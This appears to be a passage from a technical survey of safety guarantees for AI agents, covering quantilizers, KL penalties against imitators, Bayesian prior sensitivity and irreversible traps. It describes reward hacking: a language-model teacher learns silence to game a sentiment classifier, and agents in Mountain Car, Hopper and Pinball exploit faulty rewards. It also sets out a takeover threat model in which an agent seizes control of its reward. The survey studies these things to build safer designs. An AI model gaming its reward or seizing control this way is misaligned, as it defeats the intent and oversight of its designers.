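If the trusted person causes a catastrophe with probability p and the model adds stray mass s, the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is at most (p + s)/q. With q = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, this limit is 0.0001 when s = 0 and about 0.01 when s = 0.0001. The guarantee is continuous in s, but s must be no larger than p to keep the limit within twice its value at s = 0.

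Training penalizes stray mass only weakly. An imitation learner usually minimizes its log loss, and its excess loss is the KL divergence KL(trusted, learned). If the trusted person never causes the catastrophe, stray mass of s adds only about s nats to this loss, so an excess loss of 0.0001 nats per action could come entirely from stray mass. Longer actions allow more stray mass. A model with an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token has an excess loss of 0.2 nats over a 200-token plan, which allows 18 percent stray mass. Dividing 0.18 by 0.01 gives 18, and a bound above 1 doesn't limit anything.

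Testing the learned policy directly works better than relying on its loss, because the quantilizer's bound depends only on how often the learned policy causes harm. Three million samples without a catastrophe give 95 percent confidence that the policy's catastrophe rate is below one in a million, so a 0.01-quantilizer's rate is below one in ten thousand in the situations tested. The tester has to be able to recognize a catastrophic plan by reading it, and the result doesn't extend to new situations.

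Experiments give some idea of how quantilizers perform when the theory's assumptions hold only roughly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents move around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles that each give a reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile that gives an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A softmax version earned only slightly more true reward. A quantilizing agent earned about the same observed reward as Q-learning and much more true reward, with large variation between runs. The best setting depended on the number of goal tiles.

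Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three tasks with a misleading explicit reward. In Mountain Car, the reward was how far right the car was, and a car trained to maximize it parked on the right-hand hill without reaching the finish. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward and learned to fall over. In Video Pinball, the agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely, which Carey counted as a fault. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks, although the theory did not guarantee this.

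The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The harm bound applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only lower the total. Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The agent sees samples from the demonstrators instead of their true distribution, and the network it trains on the best samples only approximates a quantilizer.

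### Repeated decisions

MIRI's summary warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the caps multiply across decisions. An agent that quantilizes at q = 0.1 on six successive decisions can be a million times as likely as the trusted person to take a particular sequence of six actions. If that person would take each step one time in ten, they would complete the whole sequence one time in a million, but the agent may complete it every time.

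The designer can apply the cap once, to whole courses of action. The guarantee then holds over the agent's lifetime, but the agent gains much less. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent decisions, and the utility of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing each decision at q = 0.01 gains about 2.7 per decision. Quantilizing the whole sequence at q = 0.01 gains about 84 in total, or 0.08 per decision.

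Per-step quantilizing is safe when harms add up and each depends only on its own step, because the total is then at most 1/q times the base policy's total. It fails when harm comes from a combination of steps. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) covers a case between these extremes, in which the unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward and can depend on the agent's current state but not on the whole history. The paper shows that the agent can base its choice on the current state alone, and that an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. The value of that policy is continuous in the problem's parameters and converges as the discount factor approaches 1.

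### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers of language models typically train with a KL penalty relative to a base model that has learned to predict human text, and they rarely quantilize. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell ask whether an agent that stays close to such a base model also stays close to the people the model imitates.

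KL divergence gives no such assurance, because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and the learned base policy takes it 0.5 percent of the time. KL(trusted, base) can then be only 0.005 nats, which is excellent for an imitator. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted person, because it sometimes takes the action that person never takes. Training makes KL(trusted, base) small, but safety requires KL(agent, trusted) to be small.

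Capping the density ratio would extend both guarantees to the trusted person. If the learned policy never makes any course of action more than r times as likely as the trusted person does, then KL(agent, trusted) is at most KL(agent, base) + ln r, and a quantilizer's harm is at most r/q times the trusted person's. Both guarantees are continuous, since the bounds approach those for a perfect copy of the trusted person as r approaches 1. Ordinary imitation does not provide such a cap, because r is infinite if the model gives any probability to something the person would never do.

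### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every program that could describe the trusted person's behaviour, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights on what it sees. The agent maximizes a utility function subject to a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility requires unsafe behaviour, for example because the agent can permanently maximize its reward only by taking control of how people give the reward.

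The proof starts from any program that fits the data so far, and an event E that has never happened. We can build a second program that behaves exactly like the first until E happens, and from then on pursues near-maximal utility. It is longer by only a few pieces:

- a description of E;
- a description of the utility function;
- a number that tells the search for a good policy what value to reach;
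- a small constant amount of code.

Let Δ be the total extra length in bits. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change their relative weight, and the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

When E occurs, the imitator therefore assigns a weight of at least 2^−Δ to the hypothesis that the person will now maximize the agent's utility. An agent that acts as this hypothesis predicts has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If its budget is at least that large, it can reach near-maximal utility however safely the trusted person has always behaved. The agent can keep its whole budget until E occurs, because copying the imitator uses none of it.

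KL divergence adds up over steps, so a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a million tokens. That is enough for a Δ of about 1,440 bits, or 180 typed characters. A utility function that just adds up rewards can be described in very little code.

More training data improves the imitator's predictions in familiar situations but barely raises the KL budget that would keep the agent safe. Δ depends on the data mainly through E, which has to be new, and there are always new events with short descriptions. For example, the arrival of step number 10^100 is unprecedented when it comes and easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

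If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the maximizing policy a probability of at least about one in a million. At one in a million, by the earlier calculation, even a smaller KL budget of 1 nat lets the agent follow that policy with a probability of 9.5 percent. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole courses of action would multiply the imitator's probability by only 100, to about 0.01 percent. This is an argument for capping probability ratios, although the theorem gives only a minimum for the imitator's probability, and the true value may be larger.

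Total variation distance is worse than KL here, even with a perfect imitation of the trusted person. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the agent's utility. Moving a probability of 0.01 to any action adds the same amount to the distance, however unlikely that action was, so the agent moves it all to the best one.

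The theorem is relevant to real systems only to the extent that they resemble this imitator. No computer can run the imitator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is the main limitation of the negative result. They argue that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are moving in that direction. The assumption about near-maximal utility matters just as much, because the theorem is no cause for concern where an agent can get the highest reward by doing what its designers want.

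### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which played both parts in a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing, so they instead capped the KL divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

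The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent with 20 nats used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish silence. Continuing it then used almost no budget, because the base model now predicted more silence. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. The agent with 10 nats did not have enough budget to switch spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used most of its budget to encourage silence, with moderate success.

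They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

If the base model produces an outcome less than once in 22,000 conversations, an agent that always produces it has a KL divergence of more than 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data. They could not measure the agent's divergence from those people,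 so this is a guess about the data.

They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halves the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low KL divergence per token therefore gives little assurance of safety in a long episode, because a single departure from the base policy can change everything that follows.

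The experiment supports part of the theory, since the base model gave silence far more probability than people plausibly would and the agent exploited this. The experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it maximizes the reward. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the harm was an unhelpful teacher in a single artificial task. Of the seven training runs, Cohen and colleagues discarded one 10-nat agent because it got much less reward than the others.

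The Rényi penalties that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 are a partial remedy. They still measure distance from the learned base policy, so they limit how far an agent can exploit stray probability mass but do not remove that mass.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that errs in the safe direction. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. If one model gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

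A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is always among the plausible models.

If the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a bound on the first also bounds the second. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this to restore the guarantee, and describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." The same inequality works for a quantilizer, since an action with at most 1/q times the imitator's probability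 has at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. The agent therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to ask for help or refuse to act. When all the minimum probabilities are zero, every policy has an infinite divergence from the imitator. The designer can let the agent stop in such cases and give a utility of 0 to any course of action it leaves unfinished, so that it acts when it can.

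Requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, but the number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition and gives about 2,000 expected requests in the first million steps. In their toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the evidence that someone is misjudging their tastes becomes strong enough. The imitator started with about half a million possible models. It was run 20 times for 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. It asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

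In novel situations, the agent can exploit the ordinary Bayesian imitator. Plausible models also disagree in these situations, so the pessimistic imitator asks for help. A person therefore has to be available to respond. The designer has to choose α without knowing the initial weight of the true model. If the true model's program is 100 bits long, that weight is about 10^−30, so a 99 percent guarantee needs α below about 10^−32. A smaller α lets more models into the set and leads to more requests for help.

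Nobody has a practical version with the same proof. Restricting the models to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable but still far too slow to use. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but where catastrophes are possible, they would not endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant hypothesis. An approximation that overstates the demonstrator's probabilities by 1 percent at each of 1,000 steps adds about 10 nats to the bound. If the group omits the true model and all its members assign some probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, the bound is infinite again.

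Staying close to human behaviour rules out many strategies that would make an agent more capable, so even a perfect imitator would limit how far the agent can surpass people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

### How much quantilizing adds

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) that quantilizing gives a designer little that the generative model did not already provide. A natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a model trained on human behaviour, and the designer can already ask that model to act like an unusually capable person. To get more capability than that, the designer must lower q, which raises the bound on expected harm in proportion to 1/q. The unlikely outputs selected at small q may also include imitations of agents that are nothing like a good human,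 such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

Jermyn also considers it a poor use of computing power. Best-of-N sampling takes 100 samples to select one output in 100, which is 6.6 bits of selection, and 10,000 samples in total to double that to 13.3 bits. One commenter replied that a developer could avoid this computation by training a second model on the selected outputs. That second model is another learned distribution with its own misplaced probability, so the factor of 1/q no longer applies to it automatically. A reply to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

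The commenter who suggested the second model also defended quantilizers by comparing them with agents that do not start from human behaviour. A quantilizer is supposed to be safer than such an agent, and it can be if the training distribution is safe and the task does not need heavy filtering. The commenter considered unsafe training data a more important problem than the trade-off between filtering and safety.

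The strength of Jermyn's objection depends on how often the base policy succeeds at the task. Suppose it solves a problem on 1 attempt in 100 and causes a disaster on 1 in a million, and the designer can reliably check a solution. A 0.01-quantilizer then solves the problem every time, with at most a 0.01 percent chance of disaster. If the base policy solves the problem only once in a billion attempts, q has to be 10^−9 and the bound on the probability of disaster exceeds 1. Quantilizing can therefore make an occasional success reliable, but it gives no safety guarantee when successes are rarer than disasters. With a learned base policy, the probability of success also has to be much larger than the stray mass, and for many tasks nobody has measured that mass.

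## Small changes in a Bayesian agent's prior

When data arrive, a Bayesian agent multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis about its environment by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new weights are its posterior.

Suppose two agents run the same chemical plant. One assigns prior probability 0 to a certain valve being faulty, and the other assigns one in a million. Both see a pressure reading that is a million times likelier if the valve is faulty. The first agent's probability stays at 0, while the second's rises to about one half. Priors that differ by one millionth in total variation distance have led to posteriors that differ by about one half. If both agents are designed to shut the plant down when the probability of a fault exceeds 10 percent, only the second will do so.

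### How far an error in the prior can grow

Let L(h) be the probability of the data under hypothesis h, divided by the probability of the data under the best-fitting hypothesis. L lies between 0 and 1, and using it instead of the probability leaves the posterior unchanged. Let Z be the average of L under the prior. Z is small when the prior puts most of its weight on hypotheses that fit the data much worse than the best one.

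Take two priors at a total variation distance of e. Let p and p′ be the posterior probabilities they give to some set of hypotheses, such as all those with a faulty valve. Define f(h) as L(h)(1 − p′) for hypotheses in the set and −L(h)p′ for all others. The average of f is Z(p − p′) under the first prior and zero under the second. The values of f span a range of at most 1, so the two averages differ by at most e, which gives

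|p − p′| ≤ e/Z

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves the same rule with 2e in place of e. In the valve example, Z under the second agent's prior is about two in a million, so the bound is one half, which equals the difference between the two beliefs.

For any given data, the guarantee is continuous in the prior. But if Z is one in a million, the prior must be accurate to 10^−8 to keep beliefs accurate to 0.01. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) gives lower bounds showing that sensitivity to the prior must, in general, grow as Z falls to zero. The problem recurs at every update, because each posterior serves as the prior for the next data. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) develops error bounds for approximate methods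 that learn step by step.

A density-ratio bound on the prior avoids the magnification. If two priors agree within a factor of r on the weight of every hypothesis, the posterior weights agree within a factor of r², whatever the data, by the same argument that gave the exponential bound for the softmax policy. With r = 1.01, they agree within about 2 percent. No such r exists for the two plant agents, because one assigns zero prior weight to a hypothesis to which the other assigns one in a million.

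### The average cost of a wrong prior

When an agent's prior is slightly wrong, its beliefs become badly wrong only after data it considered unlikely, so these errors add little to its average loss. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) studies an agent that knows how its environment works but sees the state only through a sensor, and has a wrong prior over the starting state. The starting state can include fixed facts, such as whether a valve is faulty.

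For any fixed policy, a change of e in the prior changes the probability of any course of events by at most e. If the cost per step is between 0 and C, the policy's total discounted cost changes by at most Ce/(1 − γ). An agent that plans with the wrong prior loses at most 2Ce/(1 − γ), by the same three-bracket argument that covers planning in a wrong model. Kara and Yüksel's constant is twice as large because they do not use the fact that costs cannot be negative. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears once in this bound and twice in the simulation lemma, because a wrong prior introduces error only at the start, while a wrong transition model introduces it at every step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and e equal to one in a million, the loss is at most 0.0002.

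This loss is an average over the hypotheses, weighted by the true prior, so the loss under a single hypothesis of weight w can be 1/w times as large. The agent that gives the faulty valve weight 0 does very well on average because the fault is rare, but it never shuts the plant down when the valve is faulty. A guarantee that holds in every environment, not just on average, must allow for the factor of 1/w.

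### A sensor that sometimes loses its signal

The guarantee also depends on total variation distance. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, an object is at position 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent guesses which. Its cost is the square of its error. The sensor reports the true position half the time and otherwise reports 0.

If the sensor reports 1, the object is at 1 and the agent makes no error. The sensor reports 0 with probability 3/4, which is 1/2 from objects at 0 plus 1/4 from objects at 1 whose signal was lost. Given a report of 0, the object is at 1 with probability 1/3, so the best guess is 1/3. The average squared error is 1/2 × 1/9 + 1/4 × 4/9 = 1/6.

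Now suppose the agent's prior puts the object at 1/n or at 1, with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance from the true prior is only 1/(2n). But under this prior the object is never at exactly 0, so the agent takes a report of 0 as proof that the signal was lost, and guesses halfway between 1/n and 1. Any other report gives the exact position. The agent's expected loss under this prior is (1 − 1/n)²/8, which tends to 1/8 as n grows.

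In reality, the agent's guess after a report of 0 tends to 1/2, and its average cost tends to 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. However close its prior is to the true one, the agent expects a cost below the best possible, which is 1/6, and incurs a cost above it. Kara and Yüksel's preprint gives 3/16 as the limit of the best cost under the nearby priors, but 3/16 is the limit of the true cost of the policies built for those priors. The best cost under them tends to 1/8.

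The total variation distance between the two priors is 1/2 for every n, so the bound on the loss is 1, which every possible loss satisfies. In a second example with the same structure, the object is at 1/2 or 1, and the sensor shows only whether the position is at least 1/2. An agent that believes the first position is slightly below 1/2 always guesses 1. Its average loss is 1/8, twice the minimum of 1/16, although it expects to locate the object every time with zero loss.

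Noisy sensors help here, as they do with wrong transition models. Kara and Yüksel prove that it is enough for the priors to be close in Wasserstein distance if the sensor's readings change smoothly with the state, costs are bounded and continuous, and the set of actions is closed and bounded.

### The brittleness theorem

Errors can also lie in the hypotheses themselves. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider an agent that wants to estimate some quantity, such as the mean of an unknown distribution, from readings drawn from it. Each hypothesis is a possible distribution. The theorem has three premises:

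- The readings lie on a continuous scale, and the agent records them to a finite resolution.
- The probability that a reading falls in a small interval goes to zero as the interval shrinks, at a common rate for all hypotheses and positions.
- Each hypothesis can be wrong by up to some distance α, in total variation or in the Prokhorov metric, which measures weak convergence.

For any α > 0, if the resolution is fine enough, the priors within distance α of the original give posterior estimates that span at least the whole range of values the original prior allowed. This holds for any number of readings and any values they take. Two agents with almost identical models can therefore see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

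If an agent records readings to six decimal places and a hypothesis spreads them evenly between 0 and 1, each possible reading has a probability of about one in a million. Moving that millionth elsewhere makes the observed reading impossible under the hypothesis. If we alter every hypothesis in this way except those that support the conclusion we want, only the unaltered ones survive the update. In Owhadi and colleagues' example, the reading is 0.5 and the original model gives a posterior mean of 0.5. They make the reading a billion times less likely under all hypotheses except the 0.1 percent with means closest to 1, and the posterior mean moves close to 1. More data does not help, because a single reading that is impossible under a hypothesis rules it out permanently.

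A second version of the theorem fixes some features of the prior exactly and leaves the rest open. For example, a designer might specify how the first k moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, its mean square and so on) are distributed. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) shows that the possible posterior estimates of a mean between 0 and 1 spread to cover that whole interval as the readings become more accurate, for every k and every number of readings. The accuracy needed depends strongly on k. By the bound in the shorter paper, a single reading accurate to about one millionth is enough to push the highest estimate above 0.9 when k is 1. When k is 5, the bound requires an accuracy of about 10^−23.

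### Replies to the theorem

One objection is that these worst priors are contrived, since each depends on the data the agent later sees. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst cases in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, and that the bad priors are not isolated and become more numerous as data accumulate. The objection still has force when errors arise by accident before any data arrive, because an accidental gap in a hypothesis will rarely coincide with a reading. This is why the average loss stays low in Kara and Yüksel's bound. The objection is weaker if someone who knows the agent's prior can choose what data it sees.

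Limiting the probability that each hypothesis can give the data can make an agent less sensitive to small changes in its prior. In one example, the agent estimates the chance that a reading exceeds 3/4, and knows only that the mean of the unknown distribution averages 3/8. The highest estimate among priors that fit this information is 0.5. If every hypothesis must give the data a probability within a factor of 2 of a reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it is 0.99. With a factor of exactly 1, the method is perfectly robust but learns nothing, because the estimates never change. If the limit applies to each reading separately, the total allowed variation grows with the number of readings. With a factor of 1.01 per reading, the highest posterior estimate is 0.55 after 10 readings and 0.88 after 100.

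Models with few possible outcomes do not have this problem. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in ten flips, so the chance that it is the coin that always lands heads is 0.91. If the ordinary coins actually land heads 49 percent of the time, the correct answer is 0.93. An agent that believes there are 100 coins and that the ordinary ones are fair still answers 0.91. Ten flips of a fair coin have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so no tiny change in a hypothesis can rule one of them out. Having finitely many states does not alone protect a computer from the problem, because the theorem also covers finely discretized scales. The problem depends on whether the probability of one recorded outcome is large compared with the error in the hypotheses.

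Whether the posterior varies continuously also depends on the definition of "nearby". Sprungk measures the error in each hypothesis by the change in the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data. On this scale, making a reading a billion times less likely is a large change, and the posterior varies continuously. Owhadi and colleagues accept that measuring perturbations by KL divergence gives a form of robustness, but point out that the agent's numerical approximations must then be accurate in KL divergence too. Common sampling methods may converge only in weaker measures.

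*Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) changes the update instead. The agent conditions on its data being close to what the hypothesis would produce, rather than on the exact data. When KL divergence defines closeness, raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 approximates the result. With a power of 0.5, the pressure reading counts as 1,000 times more likely under the fault instead of a million times. The second plant agent's belief in the fault then rises to only 0.1 percent, close to the first agent's 0. But neither agent shuts the plant down, because the method that makes their beliefs more stable also gives real warnings less weight.

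### When data correct a wrong prior

In the coin example, suppose the agent wrongly believes that the bag holds a million coins. After ten heads, it gives the odd coin a probability of only 0.1 percent, but after 30 heads it gives 99.9 percent. Each time the prior weight is halved, the agent needs one more flip to reach the same confidence, so it can recover from a badly wrong prior as long as that prior gives the truth some weight.

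Statisticians have proved this convergence for models with finitely many parameters, under regularity conditions. Sprungk explains how it is consistent with the growing sensitivity to the prior. If the unknown is a continuous quantity, we can remove all weight from a tiny region around its true value while changing the prior by as little as we like. As data accumulate, an agent with the altered prior becomes more and more confident in some other value, and the distance between the two posteriors approaches its maximum of 1. Whether data correct an error in the prior therefore depends on where the prior has zero weight, which total variation distance does not measure.

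The effect of a wrong prior can fade in a changing environment, because old errors lose their relevance. Kara and Yüksel's review of partially observed control gives a condition under which the expected error in the agent's beliefs about the current state shrinks at every step. Let s be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and let m be the smallest overlap between the sensor-reading distributions of any two states. Each step multiplies the expected error by at most (1 − s)(2 − m), so the error shrinks if that number is below 1. With both overlaps at 0.5, the factor is 0.75, and at most about 6 percent of the error remains after ten steps. The wrong prior must give some weight to everything that is possible under the true one. The result does not cover permanent facts, such as the laws of the environment. States that differ in a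 permanent fact never lead to the same next state, so s is 0 and the factor is at least 1.

### Dogmatic priors

Learning about permanent facts requires informative data, and an agent's own choices affect what data it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can make AIXI, the theoretical agent that gives some weight to every computable environment, perform very badly. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure the length of each environment's program. For pure prediction, the choice of language changes the bound on the number of errors by only a constant, but Leike and Hutter prove that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour.

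Let π be any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Scale values so that the highest reward forever is worth 1 and no reward forever is worth 0. Leike and Hutter construct an environment N that behaves exactly like the agent's original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, N gives it zero reward forever. The new prior gives N a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. (The weights may add up to less than 1, since the agent rescales them.)

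While the agent follows π, N and the original mixture make identical predictions, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in the proof about the Bayesian imitator. The weights are 1/(1 + ε) for N and ε/(1 + ε) for the original mixture. Departing from π earns nothing in N and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.0099, so the agent follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

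For instance, a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly earns a third of the possible reward. AIXI with the corresponding prior keeps following this policy, although guessing at random would earn half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over this class of environments.

These priors are far from the original in total variation distance because N has most of the weight, but they are close in the sense that matters for prediction. With ε = 0.01, the agent can run programs in the original language with only seven extra bits. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they know of no way to single out a natural one.

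A prior change that is small in total variation distance can permanently change the behavior of a nearly indifferent agent. Suppose an agent has a routine worth 0.5 and can try a lever once. With probability 0.002 the lever gives the highest reward forever, a gain of 0.5. With probability s it destroys all future reward, a loss of 0.5. Otherwise it has no effect. The agent tries the lever only if s is below 0.002. Raising s from 0.0015 to 0.0025 changes the expected value of trying the lever only from +0.00025 to −0.00025, but the agent switches from trying it to never trying it. The routine gives no information about the lever, so the agent never corrects the error in its prior. If the lever is good, the agent misses half of the possible reward forever.

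Leike and Hutter show that a Bayesian agent's value approaches the best possible in an MDP where the agent can always get back to every state and the effective horizon grows without limit. In that class, the effect of the prior on the agent's value disappears in the long run. In the general case, AIXI still learns to predict what follows from its own policy, but not what would follow from actions it never takes. Adding exploration removes the dependence on the prior. The agent BayesExp explores enough for its average shortfall from the best possible value to go to zero in every computable environment, but this requires taking actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Avoiding such actions can leave the agent's errors uncorrected, but it can also keep the agent out of a trap.

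### Choosing for the worst prior in a set

A designer who does not trust any single prior can give the agent a set of them. Robust Bayesian analysis computes the range of posterior conclusions over the set, and the agent can choose the action with the best worst case. A common set, which Sprungk discusses, contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − e to a reference prior and weight e to any other prior. If the reference prior gives the faulty valve weight 0 and e is one in a million, the chance of a fault after the pressure reading can be anywhere from 0 to one half. An agent that acts on the upper end shuts the plant down. The choice of e matters as much as the choice of prior did, because the upper end is 0.1 percent if e is one in a billion.

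How a set of priors affects the agent's choices depends on which priors it contains. If one of them gives probability e to an environment that never gives any reward, a policy with expected value V under the reference prior has a worst-case value of (1 − e)V. This ranks policies exactly as the reference prior does, so it corrects none of that prior's mistakes. But if the designer can secure a fallback worth s in every environment, such as handing over to a person, the agent leaves it only for a policy worth more than s/(1 − e) under the reference prior. With s = 0.5 and e = 0.05, that threshold is 0.526, which gives the fallback a margin of 0.026.

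Updating each prior in the set separately can widen the agent's range of probabilities. Suppose a machine works with probability 0.5, and pulling its lever pays 1 if it works and 0 if not. A lamp shows green or red depending on whether the machine works, but the agent does not know which colour means working, so its set includes every probability that green does. After it looks at the lamp, the probability that the machine works ranges from 0 to 1, whichever colour it saw. The worst-case expected payoff from pulling the lever has dropped from 0.5 to 0, so the agent would now take a sure payment of 0.1 instead. Statisticians call this widening dilation, and Owhadi and colleagues regard brittleness as an extreme form of it.

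The agent avoids the loss if it chooses a whole policy in advance, since pulling the lever whatever the lamp shows is worth 0.5 under every prior in the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses an update rule that keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. For each prior in the set, the agent tracks how likely the data were and how much reward it expected in the cases that did not occur. The theory also allows a single hypothesis to be a set of environments, so the designer can specify constraints that the true environment satisfies without describing it in full.

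Choosing for the worst case gives a guarantee only if the set contains the truth. It also makes an agent less willing to explore. If the chance that the untried lever destroys everything ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0025 across the set, the agent acts on 0.0025 and never tries the lever.

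## Irreversible traps under a slightly wrong model

An agent that never tries a lever may miss a large reward, but it also avoids any trap the lever could lead to, where a trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach an acceptable outcome.

An agent can recover from many bad states. Suppose a robot's battery runs out and a rescue takes 50 steps, after which the robot carries on as before. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loses about 40 percent of the best possible value, because the next 50 steps carry that share of the total weight. At 0.9999, it loses 0.5 percent. If the robot instead falls into a pit with no exit, it loses all of that value at any discount factor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses this difference to define a trap as a state that, once entered, makes the agent's total shortfall grow in proportion to the number of steps, however well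 the agent acts afterwards.

A tiny transition probability can determine whether a state is a trap. The average reward of the absorbing chain jumped as soon as a fall became possible. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which the average reward jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as escape becomes possible. With discounting, a state with a small escape probability still behaves like a trap if the effective horizon is short compared with the average time to escape.

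### Possible transitions and likely transitions

A guarantee that an agent never enters a trap depends only on which transitions are possible, while a guarantee that it enters one with probability at most p also depends on how likely those transitions are.

A delivery robot has three states: a depot, a customer's site and a pit it cannot leave. At the depot it can wait or drive to the site. At the site it can return by road or by a bridge, and each return earns a reward of 1. In the designer's model, driving to the site is safe. The road leads back to the depot, except that traffic keeps the robot at the site with probability 0.2. The bridge drops the robot into the pit with probability 0.1.

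To find the policies that never enter the pit, the designer marks the pit as unsafe, then marks each state where every action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until no new states are marked. An action is safe if it cannot lead to a marked state. In this model, the designer marks only the pit, and the bridge is the only unsafe action.

The procedure uses no probabilities. If traffic really delays the robot 70 percent of the time and the bridge fails half the time, a robot that always takes the road still never falls. Those errors, 0.5 and 0.4 in total variation distance, are far larger than the simulation lemma can tolerate. The model may also include transitions that never happen, which only make the robot more cautious. The guarantee fails only if the model omits a possible transition.

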